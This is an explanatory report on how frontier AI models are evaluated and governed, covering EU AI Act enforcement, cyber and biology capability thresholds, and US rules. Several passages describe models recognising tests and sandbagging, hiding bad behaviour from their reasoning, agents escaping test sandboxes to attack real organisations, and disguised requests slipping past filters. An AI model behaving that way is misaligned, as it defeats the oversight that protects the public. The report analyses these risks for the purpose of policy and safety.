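| How the evaluators use the model | Success on a single try | At least one success in ten independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| A plain written request | 2% | 18% |
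| With hacking tools | 10% | 65% |
| With hacking tools and further training | 25% | 94% |

If the provider's tier begins at 50% success within ten tries, the model is well below that threshold in the top row and above it in the other two. An evaluator who tried only a plain request would have reported that the model was safe.

Appendix 3.2 therefore requires evaluators to match at least the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the provider's scenarios. They must also match the tools and software that ordinary users are likely to combine with it. This is a sensible minimum, but evaluators have to guess what attackers can do. The Code's rules on protecting models from theft assume outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Such a group could spend far longer on a model than a test team with 20 business days.

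Attackers can also benefit from methods that don't exist yet. The Code lists improvements in evaluation methods as grounds for updating a Model Report. But if outsiders can download a model's parameters, the provider can't recall the downloaded copies when a better method reveals a dangerous ability.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Recent models from several developers sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks artificial or seems to be an evaluation. A model that recognises a test could hide an ability, which researchers call "sandbagging", or avoid behaviour it would show elsewhere.

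Suppose a model takes a forbidden action, such as disabling a security log, in 5% of the tasks it does not identify as tests and in none of the tasks it does. If it identifies 60% of test tasks as tests, evaluators will see the action in 2% of the test tasks, less than half the true rate. If it identifies 98%, they will see it in 0.1%.

Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. If evaluators run 1,000 tasks and never see the forbidden action, they can normally be 95% sure that the true rate is below about 0.3%. But if the model recognised 980 of them as tests, only 20 tasks count as evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit rises to about 14%.

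The Code's definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming. Evaluators must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise this risk. They can make the tasks more realistic, check the model's reasoning for signs that it recognises the test, and train the model further on correct solutions to see whether its score jumps. None of these methods is conclusive, because the model may recognise a test without this appearing in its reasoning, and a score that stays low after training could mean either that the ability is missing or that the training didn't work.

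Reading the model's reasoning can also become less useful. If a provider finds bad behaviour this way and trains the model on those examples, the model may learn to avoid the behaviour, or only to leave it out of its written reasoning. The Code gives a similar example of a safeguard that makes later problems harder to detect, and requires providers to describe such limitations in the Model Report. It also lists weak elicitation as a reason for a safety margin, but evaluators can only guess how wide that margin should be when they don't know whether the model was hiding something.

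### The exemption for similarly safe models

Full testing is expensive, and repeating it for a weaker model may reveal little. The Code therefore reduces a provider's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The provider must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable. The reference model must also have been fully assessed or have been on the market before the Code's Safety and Security chapter was published in July 2025.

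The new model has to meet three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- It scores no higher on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- No known difference in its abilities, tendencies or safeguards would materially raise the risk.

The provider of such a model doesn't need outside evaluators before or after release. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly report updates. This exemption should help with the problem the drafters raised, because many of the hundreds of models above 10^25 operations will be far weaker than the best ones.

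Its weakness is that it relies on quick tests, which are the most likely to miss an ability through poor elicitation. The reference may also drift, because the text seems to allow a model that qualified in this way to serve as the next reference if it also completed the assessment process. If each new model scores one point higher than its predecessor, and the provider treats that as negligible, the fifth release will score five points higher than the original model. A provider could avoid this drift by comparing every new model with the original.

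### What companies disclose, and to whom

The AI Office receives far more information than the public does. A Model Report must include all evaluation results that help explain the risks, describe how evaluators brought out the model's abilities, and compare its scores with people's. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities. The provider may redact only what national security law requires.

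The provider also has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This lets officials check, for example, whether a model failed a task or a software bug stopped it. But if a bug affected one run in ten, five samples would miss it 59% of the time (0.9^5). Officials would need 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the bug. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it first needs a reason to suspect a problem.

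The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. Providers can leave out sensitive commercial information and details whose release would weaken their safeguards. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full account of how evaluators got a model to help with a weapon could serve as instructions. But a company that builds products on the model sees only the summary and whatever it receives under Article 53, so it may not learn that a low score came from a short test without tools.

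Outside evaluators could fill part of the gap. The Code requires providers to give an adequate number of them free access to the model after release, unless the model is exempt. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about two security incidents in summer 2026, and that the Office judged the documents insufficient.

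### The first enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the AI Office has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, as the Code's drafters had recommended.

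In July 2026 the European Commission adopted rules for testing models itself, so it no longer has to rely on what providers report. The rules also cover proceedings that can end in a fine. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can demand access to a model's parameters, its source code and the computers it runs on, including every level of access that the provider's own staff have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record the Commission's tests. Independent experts may do the testing, and the Commission has to consider any contracts they have had with providers in at least the previous twelve months.

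These powers require skilled staff. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Code's drafters had called for 100 people in the safety unit alone.

The first test of the rules concerns AI agents that escaped their test environments. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office asked both companies for more information. According to Constantin, the Office's requests to providers of the most advanced models cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* records that the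 Commission's scientific panel of independent experts also held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a provider puts a model on the market. On one reading, the Act therefore does not cover a break-out during a test, however much damage it does.

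People familiar with the case argue that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Article 55 gives this argument some support because it covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Code also covers the period before release, although it is voluntary and can't extend the law. It requires signatories to isolate models in "sandboxes", closed computing environments, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out.

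The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but an agent's accidental break-out and attack on a real company probably wouldn't count as such testing, because the Act defines it as a trial of a system for its intended purpose. The exemption also applies only before a model is on the market, so the Commission would have a stronger case if the model under test was already on sale. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market wherever they are based, so it wouldn't matter that both companies are American.

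Both interpretations have drawbacks. The evaluations in Appendix 3 can combine a provider's strongest model with hacking tools and the fewest safeguards, so a broad exemption would leave some of the riskiest stages of a model's lifecycle unsupervised. But if providers face fines for accidents during tests, they may choose milder tests, which would produce misleadingly low scores more often. The Commission could reduce this conflict by penalising poor containment rather than the dangerous abilities that a test brings out.

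On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc writes that they could begin in December or be delayed until January, and that fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. A company will have at least 21 days to respond to any preliminary findings against it. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings.

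### Stating operating conditions for agents

Most of car A's failures were predictable from how winding the road was. But an agent's performance depends on its tools, its permissions, how long it works and what it finds on the way. Ten tools that a customer can switch on or off give 1,024 combinations. Three settings for reasoning effort raise that to 3,072, and running 100 tasks in each would take 307,200 runs. A provider can test only a small share of these combinations.

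Accurate test results from short tasks can also understate the risk in longer ones. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something forbidden at each step, independently of the other steps, it will do so at least once in about 2% of 20-step tests and about 63% of the 1,000-step tasks a customer gives it.

The Code partly accounts for this. Providers must consider the software and computing power that customers can foreseeably combine with a model, and update the Model Report if new tools or more computing power materially change the risk. This works best when the provider controls the tools, because a customer can quickly connect a model to a payment system, for example, and the provider may never find out.

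Providers could instead state an agent's operating conditions as limits that software enforces, much as UN Regulation 157 requires of cars. The software might restrict the agent to listed websites, cap its spending at €200, stop it after 100 steps and make it ask a person before deleting anything. Evaluators would then test the agent within those limits.

Such limits hold only if the agent can't get around them. A car that drives into fog has usually failed to notice the edge of its domain, but an agent with hacking skills may find a way through a barrier while trying to finish its task. The agents that OpenAI and Anthropic tested in the summer reached external organisations from environments meant to contain them. Evaluators therefore have to test the barriers as well as the agent, and repeat those tests with each more capable model, since it may get through barriers that stopped the previous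 one.

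## Using cyber and biology tests to decide who may use a model

The EU's code of practice leaves it to providers to define their own tiers of dangerous ability. OpenAI published its first tiers in December 2023, before the code existed. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to new models because the models were so good at hacking.

Evaluators can test a model's ability to hack much more directly than its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Hacking happens entirely on computers, so an evaluator can have the model attempt a complete attack in a simulation. Making a biological weapon takes a person in a laboratory, so the evaluator has to measure how much the model helps that person.

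### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold ties a level of ability to safeguards that the developer commits to in advance. OpenAI calls its highest level "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of these things:

- find previously unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and build working ways to exploit them, without human help
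- devise a new attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal

An evaluator can't let a model loose on real banks and power grids to see whether it meets this definition, so other evidence has to stand in for it. The whole chain looks like this:

| Part of the threshold | OpenAI's cyber case |
|---|---|
| Ability | The definition above |
| Evidence | Simulated attacks, tests on real software in a laboratory, expert judgement |
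| Safety margin | OpenAI acts once it "cannot rule out" that a model has the ability |
| Safeguard | Isolated test environments, monitoring, limits on who may use the model and for what |

OpenAI applied the margin on 7 August 2026. Early test results for Astra, a model still in development, were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, after more tests, the company concluded Astra had reached the level, the first of its models to do so. Two days later, on 3 September, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful use (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

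Acting before the evidence is complete makes sense when one mistake would cost far more than the other. Suppose that restricting a harmless model would cost €10 million in lost sales, and releasing a dangerous one without restrictions would cause €1 billion in damage. Restricting the model then has the lower expected cost if the chance that it is dangerous is above about 1%. The rule still depends heavily on judgement, and a company in a hurry may decide too soon that it has ruled out the dangerous ability.

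OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra widely despite the rating. Under OpenAI's framework, reaching the highest level determines which protections a model needs but doesn't by itself prevent its sale.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 but did not offer to the public. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), the company gave access to Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations so that they could look for flaws in their own products. Anthropic warned that a public release might enable cyberattacks before software makers had tested their defences against the model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also offered the model to an approved list of customers. According to its *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated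 Research Preview)* (2026), AWS gave priority to companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software.

This order was meant to give defenders a head start. Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, noting that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Each flaw stays open until somebody writes a fix and users install it.

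Independent evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that says it has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

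The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that an OpenAI model soon reached a similar level to Anthropic's and also finished the simulation. AISI thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. If so, a developer can't avoid the problem just by not training its models to hack, and one company's restriction works only until a competitor catches up.

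Anthropic later offered the model's successor in two versions, Claude Mythos 5 for approved users and Claude Fable 5 for general use. According to *Behold Mythos!*, they are the same model, but Fable 5 does not respond to prompts about security, biology or chemistry. This gives the public most of the model's benefits, but anyone who gets past Fable 5's limits may reach the restricted abilities.

### A network with no planted weakness

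When designers plant a way into a network, the test shows only whether a model can find and follow it. To test for more than that, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network that simulates the office network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The builders followed many standard defensive practices and planted no way in.

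AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the result of the first test, which involved three OpenAI models:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released in 2026 | July | September | November |
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

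GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs is a small sample, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all of them, so evaluators can be 95% confident that its true success rate under these conditions is at least 78%. A technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

Both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its simulated networks before. This ability might not have shown up in a test with a planted route, because a model can follow a known kind of route with known techniques.

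The conditions differed from those of a real attack, and they pull in different directions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes most of them:

| Condition | What it means for the result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | The test measured the models' ability, and not what an ordinary customer can get from them |
| Automated defences, but no security team watching | Easier than attacking a company with a good team |
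| A setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems | Easier than starting from outside |
| No internet access | Probably harder |
| A smaller network than most, without cloud systems or real users | Fewer ways in, but less to search |

AISI explains that evaluators switch safeguards off on purpose. The extra access, however, was a mistake. The models had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold in the network. The test is therefore better evidence that they can move through a protected network than that they can break into one. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

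The test's most important gap is that it had no security team. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours, which might give an alert team time to notice and respond, but AISI didn't measure whether it would. The institute also regards the result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, because a model that succeeds every time may be capable of much more. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are not conclusive either, because the model might have succeeded with more time or different prompts, as Thesis9 notes.

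### What followed for the "Critical" rating

AISI found that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. They mainly support the second half of the rating's definition, which covers a new attack carried out from start to finish on a well-protected target. The first half requires a model to find flaws in many real systems, which a test on one simulated network can't show.

An outside evaluator, Irregular, came closer to that by testing models on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares success rates on its challenges:

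| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra is much better than its predecessor at every level except the top one, Elite, where neither model solved anything. Taken alone, the Zero Energy result might suggest that the model could break into any system. The Elite score doesn't contradict the rating, because a model needs to meet only half of OpenAI's definition.

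The UK report confirmed a decision OpenAI had already made. The company had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical three months earlier. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra with the same rating on 17 November, four days after AISI finished testing a pre-release version. The UK results became public two weeks after the launch.

OpenAI now gives customers different versions of its models according to how far it trusts them. Organisations in its Daybreak programme, which vets security specialists, got GPT-6 Astra first. Paying ChatGPT users and developers got it next, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The public version refuses more requests for help with hacking. Thesis9 reports that approved Daybreak users can get a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals, which OpenAI still monitors. Since 5 November the programme has also offered a specialised model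 that finds and confirms flaws within limits the researcher sets, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

Whether the public version is safe therefore depends on how well its safeguards work, which Zero Energy did not test. Suppose one disguised request in 500 gets past the filters. An attacker who sends 100 a day has an 18% chance of getting at least one through on the first day and a 75% chance within a week. If OpenAI closes an account after ten blocked requests, the chance falls to 2% per account, and the attacker needs a steady supply of new accounts. Filters, monitoring and identity checks protect much better together than any of them would alone. A company that reports only what its model can do leaves out the evidence about safeguards that the public needs to judge the release.

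### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, the best comparable evidence comes from watching people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They came to a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 used the internet without AI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions.

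Participants worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and a stock of materials, including some they didn't need, but no instructions. The main outcome, set in advance, was finishing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
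| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. The difference in the second row narrowly misses the usual standard for significance, and the one in the third meets it. Participants with AI also grew their cells about six days sooner and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They had not planned that analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

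Models of the same generation did far better on written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical laboratory problems written by experts. Götting and colleagues (2025), who designed it, found that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields. The novices in the trial could use o3, so a developer who relied on that test alone could have concluded that they had better help than an expert could give.

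Access to AI may have made so little difference for several reasons. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for the DNA task, and novices may not know enough to spot such errors or ask the right follow-up question. Participants with AI requested materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones. Some of the work also depends on practised manual and visual skills, such as recognising healthy cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and two in five participants with AI never uploaded a picture to it. Members of the public who asked chatbots about medical symptoms had a similar problem, because the models held far more knowledge than those people managed to get out of them.

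### What the trial can show about newer models

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people in either group finished that the comparison was weak. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

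No one can apply the result to the models of December 2026 either. Hong and colleagues point to newer, specialised biology systems that make far fewer errors with genetic sequences, and such errors were one of the main obstacles in the trial. People are also getting better at using AI. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and it doesn't apply to trained biologists, who would be better at judging a model's answers.

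The gap between written tests and laboratory work may persist as models improve, because a novice with a better model to correct a sequence still has to keep cells alive. The finding gives evaluators reason to distrust a high score on written questions as a measure of danger, but not to assume that the danger is low.

Repeating the trial for each new model would be impractical. Participants attended 37 sessions on average and worked about 22,600 hours in total. The paper appeared six months after the last session, whereas OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in eleven weeks. A developer deciding whether to release a model will usually have only written tests, short practical trials and expert opinion.

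### Anthropic's judgements in 2026

Anthropic uses a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the second judgement but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

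OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has separate evaluations for a "High" and a "Critical" level of biological ability. Having two levels lets a company add some protections early and keep the most burdensome ones for later. But a novel weapon is harder to test for than a known one, because evaluators have no existing example to compare the model's answers with.

Anthropic has also set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. On 10 November it announced that it had met this threshold. It based this judgment on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. A threshold based on a forecast gives a company more time to prepare, but a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test score.

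### How American rules use the tests

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes a company's own thresholds partly enforceable. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, and which safeguards they apply. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played.

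The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incidents covered include those in which a model gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Zero Energy tests almost exactly the ability to carry out such a cyberattack.

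California's legislators reasoned that transparency would improve accountability and public trust, and that prompt reports of serious incidents would alert the authorities to new dangers. They did not set a capability level at which a company must withhold a model. A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which encourages it to keep its promises but also to make them vague.

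New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, saying it built on California's law while the federal government lagged behind. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The bill the legislature first passed would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this ban and requires disclosure instead, as California's law does, so a bad test result does not automatically stop a release in either state.

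At the federal level, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump, on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before those standards are set. An audit could show whether a company followed its testing procedure, but it is harder to audit whether the tests themselves are good enough.

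### A sudden rise between two tests

Mowshowitz's doubt applies to cyber tests too. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it in every completed run. Anyone who assumed in July that models would still fail the test a few months later would have been badly wrong. AISI itself had expected the network to remain unsolved for much longer.

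Part of the jump comes from the way such tests work. An attack with many steps succeeds only if every step does. If each of 32 steps has the same chance of success, and a model gets one try at each, the totals look like this:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

On a task with many steps, a model whose success rate at each step improves from 90% to 99% can go from almost never finishing to finishing most of the time. The actual relationship is less simple because real models can go back and try again, but the example shows why evaluators should record partial progress as well as complete successes. Irregular's results rose steeply between the same two OpenAI models, though not from complete failure to complete success.

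Testing during development also helps. OpenAI noticed Astra's abilities almost four weeks before it released the model, which was enough time to strengthen the safeguards. But staff and other AI systems may already be using a model inside the company before tests reveal its abilities, and the tests don't protect against what happens during that time.

Evaluators also run out of hard tests. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, so evaluators can't use it to measure how much further the next model has advanced. Building a network of that difficulty might take another five months, and the next model may well arrive before then.

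### Companies that judge their own models

OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical", chose much of the evidence, gave the rating and decided that its safeguards were good enough to sell the model. It had a commercial interest in each of these decisions. OpenAI put its own product in the most dangerous category, which suggests that a company's judgement isn't always lenient, but the rating may also have appealed to customers who wanted a powerful security tool. The later decision about whether the safeguards are sufficient is more exposed to commercial pressure than the others, and outsiders have less evidence with which to check it.

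AISI and Irregular can check the first part of the judgement, but the company still decides whether to release the model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to strengthen public institutions that test models before release. That would help most if the institutions could also test the safeguards and publish their results before the launch. In the EU, the Commission has a new power to test models itself, which goes further than anything in the American rules.

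### Defenders, attackers and open models

Limiting access also hinders people who want to repair software. OpenAI has acknowledged that its restrictions on Astra will prevent some legitimate defensive work by agencies and businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Programmes such as Daybreak and Anthropic's approved list reduce this problem for the organisations they admit, but a small water supplier is harder to vet than a large technology company and may need the help more.

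Defenders face other obstacles even with full access. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that they can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if their AI agent crashes a server, but a hospital that lets an agent change its network could shut down its own wards.

Criminals can get access to AI models without applying for approval. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency blamed publicly available attack software, combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. Buying from these resellers lets attackers avoid identity checks. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so most organisations would gain more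 from installing updates and securing their passwords than from access to the strongest model. After the Zero Energy result the agency widened its warning, and the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes progress in AI as changing the risk for all organisations.

Restricting access to a model limits who can use its capabilities only until an open-weight model matches it, since anyone can download an open-weight model and remove the safeguards. AISI tested open-weight models in 2025 and found them 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber ability. It found a smaller gap in later tests. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind. If that holds, one will match GPT-6 Astra in March or April 2027. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will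 repeat the jumps that began with Mythos Preview, so catching up could take longer.

A six-month delay still helps if defenders use the time. By September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, and Martin reported then that attacks had not yet risen to match. But a fix protects only those who install it, and many hospitals and factories run equipment they can't update within six months.
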